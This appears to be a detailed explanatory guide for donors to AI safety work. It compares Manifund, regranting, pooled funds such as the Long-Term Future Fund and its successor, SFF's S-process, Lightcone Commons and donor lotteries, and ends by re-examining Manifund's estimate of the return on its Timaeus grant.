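Manifund keeps 5% of donations, so $950 of a $1,000 gift reaches the project. Manifund's *Ways to give* explains that the organisation could have raised money separately for its running costs but preferred a fee, to test whether donors think the service is worth 5%. If they don't, Manifund says, it should stop providing the service.

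Whether the fee is worth paying depends on the donor's taxes and on the recipient. Suppose a US donor itemises, is in the 24% federal tax bracket and has already given enough that year to pass the 0.5% floor. A $1,000 gift through Manifund then costs the donor $760 and delivers $950. A researcher who has no charity would get only $760 if the donor sent the money directly, so the platform delivers 25% more for the same cost. Donors who get no tax relief, including most people outside the United States, lose 5% of their gift to the fee. If the project is already a registered charity, an American can deduct a direct gift and avoid the fee.

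### Who supplies the money

Between 1 January and 1 November 2026, donors gave $7.05 million to about 167 projects through the site, according to Manifund. In all of 2025 they gave about $5.9 million to 144 projects. The average project received a little over $40,000 in both years.

Individual grants are usually much smaller. Regrantors made 146 grants between April 2025 and June 2026, half of them for about $6,000 or less. Many paid for a trip to a conference or a few weeks of research. The largest was Nanda's $200,000 grant for Forethought, which studies how the world might handle the arrival of superintelligent AI.

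Manifund does not publish a total for small donors, but its other figures put a ceiling on it.

| Source of the money, 2026 up to 1 November | Amount |
|---|---|
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | $2.77m |
| The grantmaking.ai round, paid for by one donor | $1.0m |
| Regrantors, January to June only | about $0.84m |
| Everyone else, including regrantors since July | about $2.4m |

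The last row is the total minus the other rows. It would be $3.4 million if Manifund counts the grantmaking.ai round separately. It includes gifts from wealthy individuals who choose their own projects, so small donors probably gave much less than $2.4 million.

The eight projects that received the most from regrantors in the 2025 programme raised $1.24 million in total, 90% of it from regrantors. Six of them, including Forethought and Lyptus, got little or nothing from anyone else. The exceptions were Lightcone Infrastructure, which raised $103,000 of its $238,000 from other donors, and Apart Research, a training and research group that raised $20,000 of its $135,000 from other donors. Ranking projects by regrantors' money makes regrantors look important, and small donors may matter more to projects further down the list. But someone who gives to a project that several regrantors have already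 backed usually adds only a little to their money.

A small gift is more likely to make a difference before the regrantors arrive. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring what goes on inside AI models, started on Manifund as a request for $2,500, which a few small donors could have covered on their own.

### What a platform adds besides payment

Many wealthier donors give through a *donor-advised fund*, an account from which they recommend gifts after taking the tax deduction. Most of these funds pay only established charities, which rules out independent researchers and people changing careers. Manifund is a charity, so it can receive the money and pass it on to them.

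It can also lend to companies or invest in them. JueYan Zhang, who runs AISTOF, used it to invest $400,000 in Equistamp and lend $400,000 to the research lab Ink & Switch. Any money the companies repay goes back into the account for other projects. A small donor is unlikely to make such a loan, but if a for-profit company asks for a gift, the donor can reasonably ask why it isn't seeking a loan.

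Manifund says it can turn grants around in days. That is only slightly faster than BlueDot's five-day average for rapid grants, but much faster than the three months Coefficient allows for some applications.

Small donors who worry about why nobody else has funded a project can also look for the reason in the public comments. When Nanda gave $60,000 to a blogging fellowship run by the magazine *Asterisk*, he wrote that it had "fallen through the cracks of the existing funding ecosystem" and that adverse selection was therefore not a problem. Donors still have to decide whether he is right.

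Manifund argues that these reasons also help larger funders later. Its best-documented example is Leech's survey of AI safety research, which Nanda helped to start. Chen mentioned the survey in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, and Manifund says this led Coefficient Giving to pay for the rest. A large funder therefore found a small project through public information, but that information was Chen's post, which he could also have written about a private grant.

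Timaeus, a research group that raised $143,000 on the site in August 2023, is better evidence that the comments themselves matter. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, funded it first. The comments on the proposal show that Rachel Weinberg and Ryan Kidd then added money from their own budgets because of his endorsement. However, they were regrantors on the same site and could have asked him for his opinion. Manifund says the regrantors' reasons were also useful evidence when Timaeus applied to larger funders such as SFF. That is plausible but hard to check, since SFF's evaluators would have had an application and could have asked for references anyway.

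Hubinger's published reasons are probably more useful to a small donor than to SFF, because the small donor has no other way to learn what he thinks.

### The grantmaking.ai round

*$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) invited applications in June 2026 for grants of $5,000 to $50,000. The organisers chose that range because large funders find it hard to evaluate such small requests at a reasonable cost. Anton Makiievskyi, an individual donor, supplied the $1 million, and Manifund paid it out.

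Applicants did not need a legal entity. Most of each application was public, though applicants could keep sensitive details private. Anyone could comment, and the organisers set aside $100,000 for the best commenters to give away. Leech, Kidd and Marcus Abramovitch, a trader who had given more than $1.5 million to charity, assessed the applications. Those submitted by 13 July got priority, and the organisers aimed to make all decisions by 28 July.

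They screened out 143 of the 581 applications, and the 33 projects they funded received an average of $30,303. About 6% of all applicants got money. The rate was almost the same in Alexander's 2025 round, where 42 of 654 succeeded. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), he told the rejected applicants that many of them had great ideas. He rejected some because the evaluators could not investigate them deeply enough, or because the money ran out.

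A small donor could start with the 58 endorsed applicants that got nothing, checking first whether each project still needs the money. According to Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* (2026), applicants agreed to report other funding only while the round lasted, so a page from July may not list a grant that arrived in September. Grant winners must post public updates every quarter, which will eventually show what the $1 million bought.

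Before the launch, *We're building grantmaking.ai* set a target of about $1 million a month if the first round went well. It also described a permanent public database where each group would keep its cash position and fundraising goals up to date, instead of answering the same questions from every funder. The main users would be people with $100,000 to $10 million to give, although a donor with $1,000 could read the same pages.

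The organisers were more cautious in their retrospective of 14 August. Manifund reports that they had "many ideas for the future" but needed time to settle their plans, and by 1 November they had not announced a second round. The first round showed that a small team can distribute $1 million within about a month, but it is too early to know whether the team chose well.

### Using Trace to see who has already paid

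Manifund's Trace database, launched in August 2026, collects public records of AI safety grants. By November it covered $3.5 billion in more than 4,900 grants from over 800 funders. Anyone can search it for free by recipient, funder or cause, or download the data.

A donor thinking of giving $1,000 to a research group can look up the group's grants by date to see how recently it was funded and whether it depends on one funder. If the two largest grants came from Coefficient Giving and SFF, Moskovitz may have paid for part of both. The donor can also check a founder's claim that nobody has ever supported the project. If the list shows earlier grants, the founder should have a good explanation for them.

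An empty list is much weaker evidence, because Trace's data is incomplete. Trace puts AISTOF's giving since 2023 at $47 million but can match only 9% of that to particular grants, so the entries for most groups AISTOF has supported will not show its funding. Trace also relies partly on Coefficient's own list, which omits the grant of more than $70 million to Redwood. Manifund had not yet added Lightcone Commons when it described its sources in late August.

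Some of the database's entries are guesses. AI assigns most of the cause-area labels, and Manifund estimates totals for funders that do not report their giving. These guesses help describe the field as a whole but can mislead a donor checking one group. The database also records how much money a group has received, but not how much it still needs. After searching it, the donor should ask the founder, "Has anyone paid or promised you money that isn't listed here?"

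### All-or-nothing thresholds

Manifund's minimum sum protects donors from paying for a project that cannot start. If a researcher needs $30,000 to leave a job for six months, $5,000 may achieve nothing. When one prospective applicant raised this problem before the grantmaking.ai round, the organisers advised setting the minimum at the full $30,000, so that the applicant would receive either enough to leave the job or nothing.

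A donor who offers $500 to such a project loses little if the appeal fails, because they can give the money to another project. But they still have a reason to wait and see whether others will give, and if everyone waits, the appeal fails.

A *dominant assurance contract*, which Manifund has also tried, encourages people to pledge rather than wait by promising them a refund and a bonus if the project misses its funding target. Suppose a project needs $10,000 from 20 donors giving $500 each. If only 15 pledge, each gets the $500 back plus a $25 bonus, which costs the founder or a sponsor $375. If all 20 pledge, the project goes ahead and nobody gets a bonus. Someone who expects the appeal to fail therefore gains by pledging, which makes failure less likely. Whoever funds the bonuses takes on the risk, so the method suits a founder who is fairly confident of finding enough donors.

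A founder who sets the minimum too low may have to deliver something much smaller than the proposal describes. For example, a founder who asks for $50,000 but sets the minimum at $5,000 may end up with $8,000. Before giving, a donor should ask what the founder will do with the money raised so far. The answer is easy to judge if the founder has priced a smaller version of the project, as Leech did with his survey.

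### Quadratic funding

Ordinary matching rewards the amount of money a project raises. *Quadratic funding* gives much more weight to the number of people who gave it. Each project's ideal total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its gifts:

**Total = (√gift 1 + √gift 2 + √gift 3 + …)²**

The match is that total minus the gifts. Three projects might each raise $1,000 in a round with $10,200 for matching. The formula's matches would total ten times the pool, so each project gets a tenth of its full match.

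| Project | Gifts | Ideal match | Actual match |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 gifts of $10 | $99,000 | $9,900 |
| B | 4 gifts of $250 | $3,000 | $300 |
| C | 1 gift of $1,000 | $0 | $0 |

The idea is that 100 people giving $10 each are better evidence of a widely shared benefit than one person giving $1,000. A small donor can have a surprisingly large influence. If a second person gave $10 to project C, its match would rise from nothing to about $20. But that $20 would come out of the matches for A and B, so the gift would be worthwhile only if C was at least as good as they were.

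The method is easy to cheat. If C's donor split the $1,000 among 100 fake accounts, C and A would receive about $5,024 each, and B's match would fall to $152. Even without cheating, the method favours projects with many fans over those that few people can understand. A popular video series could easily attract 100 donors, while a proof about the behaviour of AI agents might attract four experts.

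Manifund has combined quadratic funding with "airdropped microgrants", small sums that it gives participants to donate. This brings in people who would not have spent their own money, and makes the result less likely to reflect only who can afford to give. But people may choose less carefully when the money is free.

### Impact certificates

In an impact market, backers fund a project by buying shares of an *impact certificate*, which entitle them to part of any later reward. A founder who needs $5,000 might sell half of the certificate to a backer for that amount. If a funder later judges the finished work to be worth $20,000 and buys the certificate at that price, the backer and the founder receive $10,000 each. If the work turns out to be worthless, the backer loses $5,000 and the later funder pays nothing.

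Somebody has to put a price on the finished work, which is hard even when the projects are similar. In *Austin's Scores*, a judge of forecasting projects could imagine changing any of the valuations by a factor of two in either direction. In the example, that would put the price anywhere from $10,000 to $40,000. For the same work, the backer could break even or get back four times the investment.

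The judge was more confident about the ranking than about the prices, and admitted to being influenced by how much the projects had raised and how long they had taken. This influence is a serious problem for certificates, because founders paid according to their costs have no reason to keep them down. The results also seemed to depend on a few successes. If most certificates are worth little, a small backer who buys only one will probably lose money.

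A purchase agreement makes the reward more predictable by fixing the price in advance. One donor on Manifund offered $10,000 for three long essays from *The New Critic*. This works for essays, which the buyer can count and read, but less well for research whose result nobody can specify beforehand.

None of these experiments has produced a clear winner. Manifund still calls the best way to fund public goods "an unsolved problem" and plans to keep trying new methods. Most of the money on its site in 2026 came from people who read proposals and picked the ones they liked.

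### Herding, thin checking and missing proposals

Public comments can make several donors look more independent than they are. Suppose 30% of proposals are good, and that a regrantor would endorse 70% of the good ones and 30% of the rest. One endorsement raises the chance that a proposal is good to 50%. Three independent endorsements raise it to 84%. If the second and third regrantors endorsed the proposal only because they trusted the first, as partly happened with Timaeus, the chance is still close to 50%.

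The grantmaking.ai organisers considered hiding reviewers' scores from one another but decided against it for their first round. Someone had suggested collecting opinions privately before the discussion and comparing them with later ones, to see how much people were influenced by each other. A donor can do something similar by reading the proposal and choosing an amount before looking at the comments.

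Donors may also wrongly assume that somebody else has checked a project thoroughly. Manifund has about two full-time staff. If they had done nothing but examine the 167 projects funded up to November, they would have had under three working days per project, and they also had to make payments, run the site and build Trace. In the grantmaking.ai round, 438 applications passed screening. Even with only one reader per application, the three reviewers would have had 146 each, or about seven every working day for a month. A respected researcher who leaves a short comment may know the founder's work well or may have spent ten minutes on the proposal, and the donor can ask which.

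Some good projects never appear on an open platform. A researcher may not want their employer to know they plan to leave, and a policy group may not want its opponents to read its strategy. A team studying how AI could help somebody build a weapon should not publish every detail. Keeping part of an application private helps, but small donors must then ask for that part or give without seeing it. These projects often suit a funder who can promise confidentiality.

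Manifund also depends on large givers, even though anyone can donate. AISTOF and the single donor behind the grantmaking.ai round supplied about 53% of the money that passed through the platform in 2026 up to November, assuming Manifund's total includes the round. If AISTOF pays the usual 5% fee, it contributed about $139,000 to Manifund's running costs in those ten months, out of roughly $350,000. AISTOF could move its grants elsewhere at any time, and replacing them would take more than 5,500 gifts of $500.

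## Letting someone else choose: regrantors, pooled funds and evaluator panels

Donors who don't have time to read proposals can leave the choice to somebody who knows the field. They can give to a regrantor, who makes grants alone, or to a *pooled fund*, whose managers combine gifts from many people. Donors with more money can follow the advice of a panel of evaluators. In a *donor lottery*, one donor drawn at random decides where everyone's money goes.

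The table compares the terms as they stood on 1 November 2026.

| | Minimum gift | Fee | Time to a decision | What donors can read | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund regrantor | None stated, but aimed at people giving $50,000 or more a year | 5% | Under a week at best, including payment | Every grant, with reasons | One regrantor, subject to Manifund's veto |
| Transformative AI Fund | None | None stated | 6–8 weeks, currently longer | No grants or reports yet | The fund's staff |
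| SFF | No published way to join | None stated | About five months, or as little as a week for an early grant | Amounts for each group | Tallinn and Moskovitz, advised by evaluators |
| Lightcone Commons | About $50,000 a round | 5% | About two months after the deadline | Applications and most evaluations, for participating funders | Each funder, or the evaluators they choose |
| Donor lottery | Set by the organiser | Set by the organiser | Up to the winner | Up to the winner | One donor, drawn at random |

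### Regranting

The FTX Future Fund pioneered regranting in 2022, and its staff found it very promising for discovering new people and projects. After FTX collapsed, Manifund started its own programme in 2023. This had about $2 million, most of it from one anonymous donor, whereas the Future Fund had distributed about $100 million in six months. Manifund gave 14 regrantors budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 each. Unlike the Future Fund, it published every grant and let anyone add to a regrantor's budget, but it did not pay regrantors for their time.

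One reader of the launch post, who had made grants at the Long-Term Future Fund, preferred to work in a team and warned that regrantors might not spend their budgets. Austin Chen replied that spending had been slower than expected. Another reader objected that Chen's wife had a $50,000 budget although she was young and had no record as a grantmaker. Chen answered that she worked on the site and that they both needed to use it as regrantors to build it well.

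Manifund has run a programme every year since. It raised $2.25 million for 2025, and 13 regrantors gave away about $2 million that year. Manifund (2025) looks for people with good judgement who can spend at least five hours a month on grants and who don't already have easy access to a funder's money. It asks them to favour small, urgent projects in their own networks that large funders have not heard of. For example, it was less excited by Evan Hubinger's grant to MATS than by his grants to people he had mentored there, who had less money and were less visible. Regrantors also have their closest personal ties to recipients like these.

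A regrantor who gives away $100,000 a year and works on it five hours a month spends about an hour on every $1,700, compared with an hour on about every $15,000 at Coefficient.

Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. Nobody can know every promising person in the field, so a professional with $30 million to give will miss some and eventually fund weaker projects. A researcher with $100,000 only needs to know of a few good projects.

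Suppose a new regrantor has $100,000 and knows of a $20,000 project that would do three times as much good per dollar as the professional's last grant, and $40,000 worth of projects that would do 1.5 times as much. The regrantor funds these and spends the remaining $40,000 on whatever else turns up, which does 0.7 times as much. On average, the $100,000 does 1.48 times as much good per dollar as the professional's last grant. If BlueDot would have funded the best project anyway, and instead spends that money on a grant that does as much good per dollar as the professional's last one, the average falls to 1.08. If the regrantor spent a second $100,000 entirely on projects in the 0.7 group, it would do less good per dollar than the professional's last grant.

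The argument's weakest point is its assumption that a newcomer can recognise the best projects. Manifund itself noted in 2025 that grantmaking may improve with practice, in which case experienced people would achieve more with the same budget. The argument also makes regrantors look better by comparing one person's best ideas with another's worst. For a small donor choosing between a regrantor and a small pooled fund, the relevant comparison is with that fund's next grant. A fund with $1 million is still near the top of its list, so its next grant may be much better than the last one in a $30 million budget.

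The claim also gets harder to defend as the programme grows. In 2026 Manifund hoped to raise $5 million, enough to give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each and 20 others $50,000 each, with some left for top-ups. That is nearly three times as many regrantors as in 2025. The next 20 are unlikely to know as many neglected projects as the first 13, so it is sensible to start them on smaller budgets and give more to those who choose well.

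Manifund also wants regrantors who work at AI companies to fund part of their regranting budgets themselves, now that they have more money. Small donors can add to the budget of a regrantor whose published grants they like. A gift to someone with $80,000 unspent may not lead to a grant for months, so it is worth checking the regrantor's remaining budget first.

### The Long-Term Future Fund and its successor

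From 2017 to 2026, a donor who wanted a pooled fund for AI safety usually chose the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which was part of the Centre for Effective Altruism. According to EA Funds, it made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000. Anyone could apply at any time without an introduction. The managers mostly did research or ran organisations, and made grants part-time. They scored each application, and the fund generally paid for those with a high enough average score.

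A donation to a pooled fund pays for its next grant, not the past grants it is known for. The LTFF helped donors judge what their money would fund by publishing analyses of its marginal grants and anonymised descriptions of applications it had narrowly rejected. Donors could decide whether to give to the fund by asking whether they would gladly have funded those applications.

The fund later became less active and less open. It made 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024 but only 20 in 2025, and its last full report covers grants only up to March 2024. When it closed in August 2026, it had about $3.7 million left, roughly three times what it had granted in 2025. Some donations had probably gone unspent for a long time, which matters to anyone who thinks the work is urgent.

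In *Closing the LTFF*, Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, gave several reasons for closing it. He and the other managers thought their other work did more good. Some of the grants that excited him most went to individuals, companies or projects close to policy, and these created legal or reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, so he found himself considering only grants the Centre could easily handle. Other funders had also begun making many of the grants that people once sought from the LTFF.

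About $2.8 million of the remaining money was to go to existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone Commons, with the LTFF's managers still choosing the grants. The other $0.9 million went to a new fund with a different team. The managers split the money this way because donors had trusted them personally, but the split also shows that donors to a pooled fund cannot be sure who will eventually spend their gift.

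The new fund is the Transformative AI Fund, run by Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation. It typically gives $10,000 to $150,000 to individuals, new organisations or new projects at existing ones. It expects most of its grants to achieve little and a few to make up for the rest.

The fund has published almost nothing that donors can use to judge it. By 1 November no grants had appeared in its public database, although none of EA Funds' other funds had posted grants from that quarter either. It has promised its first quarterly report before the end of 2026, including figures on how fast it answers applicants. It asks donors to judge it by its reports rather than its launch post. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, the page for donors, advertises "a full-time team that sees thousands of applications", but in November Lundin was the team's only full-time member.

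Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* lists the new fund as one that donors can support but does not recommend it, because Giving What We Can has not evaluated it. The organisation evaluated the LTFF in 2023 and decided to rely on it, and still thinks specialist pooled funds are generally the best way to give in this area.

A donor deciding in December 2026 could reasonably wait a few weeks for the fund's first report. The report would be most useful if it described the weakest application the fund accepted, the best one it rejected and how much money the fund has left. A donor who knows Lundin's earlier work and trusts his judgement has less reason to wait, since the fund says it could use several times its initial $1 million.

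### How the S-process divides money

The LTFF combined its managers' scores into one decision. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) instead uses the *S-process*, short for "simulation process", which lets evaluators disagree and gives each of them some influence over the money. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes the main steps.

1. Groups apply, and evaluators read the applications and investigate the ones that interest them.
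2. For each group, an evaluator draws a curve that shows how much good the first dollar would do and how the value of another dollar falls as the group receives more.
3. The evaluators discuss the applications and adjust their curves.
4. The funder draws similar curves for the evaluators, to show how much money to entrust to each.
5. Software allocates the money a dollar at a time. Each evaluator's next dollar goes to the group where that evaluator thinks it would do most good, taking into account what the group has already received from everyone.
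6. The funder can make final changes.

Suppose Ann and Ben are evaluating a research lab and a campaign group. The funder trusts them equally and gives each $50,000 to allocate.

| | Value of the first dollar | Fall in value for each $10,000 received |
|---|---|---|
| Lab, according to Ann | 10 | 1 |
| Lab, according to Ben | 8 | 1 |
| Campaign, according to Ann | 3 | 0.5 |
| Campaign, according to Ben | 6 | 0.5 |

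Both start by giving to the lab. Once it has $20,000, half from each of them, Ben thinks another dollar there is worth 6, the same as the campaign's first dollar. He switches to the campaign. Ann keeps giving to the lab, which makes another dollar there worth even less to Ben, so he never switches back. The lab ends up with $60,000 and the campaign with $40,000.

If Ben had been the only evaluator, he would have given $30,000 of his $50,000 to the lab and $20,000 to the campaign. Because Ann is paying for most of the lab, he can give $40,000 to the campaign, which he thinks she undervalues.

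Ben could do slightly better by lying. If he pretended to think the lab's first dollar was worth only 5, all his money would go to the campaign, and each group would get $50,000. By his real curves, that split is about 2.5% better than the one he would get by being honest. Mowshowitz accepts that people can game the system a little but thinks they cannot do so without making it obvious.

An honest mistake in drawing a curve can also have a large effect. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, discussed below, an evaluator describes an experienced colleague whose curves at first implied that no applicant could use more than $1.7 million. The colleague changed some of the curves after the evaluator objected.

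The funder's curves matter as much as the evaluators'. In 2025 SFF had two groups of three evaluators, one focused on freedom and the other on fairness, and expected each group to direct $2 million to $4 million. Because of Tallinn's choices, the freedom group directed $14 million and the fairness group $1.8 million. In 2026 the freedom group directed $31 million, again against an estimate of $2 million to $4 million. An applicant therefore cannot predict how much it will get, even if it knows which evaluators like it.

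### Speculation grants and the disputes of 2026

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gives about 40 people, called speculators, budgets for *speculation grants*, which they can make quickly and on their own, so that not every project has to wait for the annual round. Speculators have about $20 million between them, up from $4 million when the programme began, according to *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*. An applicant can get an answer in as little as a week, although there is no fixed timetable, according to *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work*. In April and May 2026, speculators approved over $8 million.

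A speculation grant also guarantees a project a place in the main round. Evaluators can add projects without one, but more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. Evaluators therefore see fewer weak applications, but who gets a thorough review depends largely on one quick judgement.

The 2025 results give a partial check on the speculators' judgement. Among the groups that SFF listed as recommended for funding, only seven had received more from a speculator than their final recommended amount, by a total of $590,000. This is reassuring, but the list leaves out groups that were not recommended at all, where the worst misjudgements would be.

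SFF's 2026 round had about two-thirds more applications than its 2025 round. One of the evaluators complained in *SFF is very suboptimal* of faulty software, little training and far more work than the promised 30 hours. SFF had asked evaluators to rate their interest in 150–200 applications in one hour, or about 20 seconds each. Decisions took five months. The evaluator guessed that SFF's grants probably did more than half as much good as a better system could do with the same money.

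SFF's staff disputed some details. They said evaluators had to form opinions on only 50 applications. They also said the fault that had stopped people finishing the initial ratings affected three proposals and took less than a day to fix. Another evaluator from the round endorsed the criticism, and Mowshowitz called it valid while remaining positive about SFF overall.

The shortage of time looks serious given the amounts involved. If the 12 evaluators had each worked 30 hours, they would have had one hour for every $175,000 recommended. Even if they had worked three times as long, they would have had one hour for every $58,000, which is still much less time per dollar than a busy Coefficient grantmaker has. However, many applicants were already familiar from earlier rounds, and speculators had looked at most of them first.

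A separate dispute concerned who had the final say. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which organises the rounds, can refuse to pass on a grant that the evaluators recommend. A panel of outside organisations advises SFC, but SFC decides. In 2026 SFC at first told evaluators that the panel could veto contested grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) calls that a miscommunication, for which SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, took responsibility.

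Ashkie acknowledged that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and that SFC had not forwarded some of the grants the evaluators recommended. SFC also said it does not want to support people who advocate violence or work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. In October SFF withdrew a recommendation for one researcher because of his public statements, but a speculator's grant to him had already gone out.

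The panel gives SFC useful knowledge about possible harm, but its members may compete with the groups they assess. SFC chose them from organisations it had worked with or recommended for funding. SFC tells evaluators how many opinions were positive and negative but keeps each organisation's answers private, so that the organisations can speak freely. An outsider cannot tell whether an objection came from someone with better information or from a rival.

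### Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka, who helped design SFF's speculation grants, set up Lightcone Commons to offer a version of the S-process to more donors. Evaluators can ignore applications outside their field, and applicants don't need a speculation grant first. Funders see the applications and most of the evaluations before they commit any money. They can follow one evaluator, divide their money among several or choose groups themselves.

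In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka suggests that funders expect to give around $50,000 or more in a round, and that they spend about 10 hours choosing evaluators to follow or about 50 hours choosing groups directly. If a funder values their time at $50 an hour, the 10 hours spent choosing evaluators are worth $500, which is 1% of a $50,000 gift but 10% of a $5,000 one. The 5% fee is charged on top of the grants, so giving away $50,000 costs $52,500.

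Funders who want to support the same project share its cost in proportion to their total budgets. If two funders have equal budgets, and one wants the project to receive up to $100,000 in total and the other up to $150,000, they split the first $100,000 equally and the second funder pays the last $50,000.

A small funder changes little by agreeing with a large one. Suppose a donor with $50,000 and Jaan Tallinn with $10 million both want to give a project $100,000. The donor pays about $500 and Tallinn pays the rest. If the donor agrees with Tallinn about everything, the $50,000 mostly lets Tallinn fund projects slightly further down his own list. The donor has more influence by supporting good projects that Tallinn ranks too low to fund.

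Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct. If the first round distributes $45 million at the full fee, its 15 evaluators will earn an average of up to $60,000 each. The fee may attract people who would not do the work unpaid, but evaluators earn more if they persuade funders to give more, and earn nothing for advising a funder to wait.

Projects that cannot wait for the next funding round can get money from "direct grantors", who work much like speculators. If a direct grantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 allocated to that project in the next round goes back to the grantor. A direct grantor therefore loses budget only on projects that the evaluators later value at less than the early grant.

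Manifund reported that the first round had grown from an expected $15–25 million to about $45 million. By 1 November Lightcone Commons had not published a list of grants or a final total, though it seemed to have told applicants the outcome. Manifold Markets, for example, announced that it would receive $275,000. The second round is due to close in mid-December, and the platform hopes to run one every month after that.

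Until Lightcone Commons publishes its results, a new funder has to rely mainly on what they know about the evaluators. Several have long public records as writers or grantmakers, which are more useful to someone who has read Mowshowitz or Scott Alexander for years than to someone who would have to start with 10 hours of reading.

### Donor lotteries

A donor lottery gives a small donor a chance to direct one large gift instead of a guaranteed small one. Suppose 100 people each put $1,000 into a pot, and one of them, chosen at random, decides where the $100,000 goes. Each person has a 1% chance of directing the pot, so the expected amount each directs is still $1,000 (0.01 × $100,000).

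The lottery makes more research worthwhile. Forty hours of research at $50 an hour costs $2,000, which is twice a $1,000 gift but only 2% of a $100,000 gift. Only the winner has to do the research, so an entrant with a 1% chance of winning spends an average of 24 minutes on it, worth $20. If the research leads to a choice that does 30% more good, entering is worth 0.01 × $130,000 − $20 = $1,280, compared with $1,000 for giving alone without research.

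The winner also has more options. With $100,000, a donor can join a Lightcone Commons round or one of Longview's private funds, pay a specialist to check a proposal, or fund a new group for its whole first year. Winners can also give the money to a pooled fund if they research the options and find nothing better.

On average, the lottery doesn't give people with bad judgement more influence than they had before, because an entrant's 99 fellow donors would have given away their own $99,000 anyway. It does make harm more likely where a dangerous project needs $100,000 to start and none of them could have paid for it alone. The organiser can reduce that risk by keeping a right to refuse grants, as Manifund does.

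The calculation depends on the winner doing the research. A donor who would give $100,000 to the same well-known group they would have given $1,000 gains nothing by entering. Donors may also lose interest if they have a 99% chance of not getting to choose, and many people give partly because they enjoy following a project they picked.

Manifund's November survey of AI safety funders does not list a donor lottery, so people who want one may have to organise it themselves. Five friends who each plan to give $10,000 could draw lots to decide who researches where all five should give. Each would have a one in five chance of directing $50,000, and nobody would need to hand money to the others.

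### Does pooling average away good ideas?

Some people in the field object to pooling because it replaces many donors' views with one. A donor who values campaigning and another who values mathematics may both end up funding the same uncontroversial policy research. Large funders already favour that kind of work, so the donors lose their main advantage, which is that they disagree with those funders.

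How much this happens depends on the method. Suppose four people score an unusual project 10, 0, 0 and 0, and a conventional one 4, 4, 4 and 4. A fund that requires an average of at least 3 will reject the unusual project, which averages 2.5, and accept the conventional one. In the S-process, the person who gave the unusual project a 10 can fund it from their own share. But if the other three gave it a 0 because they thought it was dangerous, averaging would have been safer.

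In 2025, for example, SFF used a simulated evaluator alongside its 12 human ones that averaged all their curves. It directed $676,000 to FAR.AI, almost three-quarters of what SFF recommended for that group, but nothing to MIRI. SFF still recommended $1.6 million for MIRI, most of it conditional on matching gifts, and 97% of that came from the three freedom evaluators. A fund that averaged the same 12 people's views might have given MIRI nothing. However, the simulated evaluator had only $3.6 million to direct, and might have funded MIRI if it had had more.

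The main reply to this objection is that most donors lack the time or information to form a judgement worth preserving. EA Funds argues that people giving alone tend to support whatever is easiest to find, which often needs their money least. A thousand donors who each spend four hours choosing put in as much time as two full-time grantmakers do in a year, but if they all read the same few fundraising appeals, they will learn far less and may choose much the same groups.

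EA Funds also accepts that some well-informed, well-connected donors can find better opportunities than a fund would. Such donors may know of only one or two of these projects and can delegate the rest of their giving. For example, a donor with $5,000 might give $1,000 to a former colleague whose work they know well and the other $4,000 to a regrantor who knows the field better.

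## How early grants turned out and what the record can show

When donors ask how earlier grants turned out, funders mostly answer with their best examples. Manifund's example is Timaeus. In August 2023 four Manifund regrantors gave $143,000 to a planned six-month study of how structure forms inside neural networks during training, and the researchers launched Timaeus that October. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, the organisation with the $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Manifund values the regrantors' stake at $7.6 million, which is 53 times what they paid and more than Manifund's entire regranting budget to date ($5.2 million).

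### Where the 53 comes from

Manifund treats Timaeus as a start-up whose donors bought shares. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, nearly all from the regrantors and from SFF, which gave $455,000 that autumn. Manifund credits Timaeus with a fifth of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, and divides that $32 million by the $599,700 Timaeus raised.

**$32,000,000 ÷ $599,700 = 53**

Manifund states two assumptions that let it treat this ratio as a return. The first is that all the money from one year counts as a single round, so the regrantors get no extra credit for giving before SFF did. The second is that Timaeus sells the same fraction of itself every year. If 20% of it cost $599,700 in 2023 and $32 million in 2026, the whole organisation would be worth 53 times as much.

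But a start-up that sells 20% of itself every year issues new shares each time, so earlier backers hold a smaller fraction. After rounds in 2024, 2025 and 2026, the 2023 donors would hold 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% of their original fraction, and the people who funded Timaeus in between would hold the rest. The return would then be 27 and the stake would be worth $3.9 million, less than the regranting budget. If Timaeus sold only 10% a year, the stake would be worth $5.6 million.

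Part of the Resolution grant is also uncertain. According to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base grant, and the other $52 million depends on the organisation's hiring progress and computing needs. The table shows Manifund's calculation with one part changed at a time.

| Change | Return | Value of the $143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | $7.6m |
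| Timaeus gets half the credit for Resolution's grant | 133 | $19.1m |
| Only the $108m base grant counts | 36 | $5.15m |
| Donors in each later year take a 20% share | 27 | $3.9m |
| Timaeus gets 5% of the credit | 13 | $1.9m |
| Resolution doesn't count, only the $3.5m Coefficient gave Timaeus in 2025 | 5.8 | $0.8m |

Manifund meant 20% to be a cautious share of the credit, since about half of Resolution's founders came from Timaeus. Resolution names seven founders, four of them from Timaeus, including Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured post in mathematics for this research. But Coefficient describes Resolution as led by Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist at the British government's AI Security Institute and had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. The right share depends on how much less Coefficient would have given Irving without Timaeus, which can't be inferred from the number of founders.

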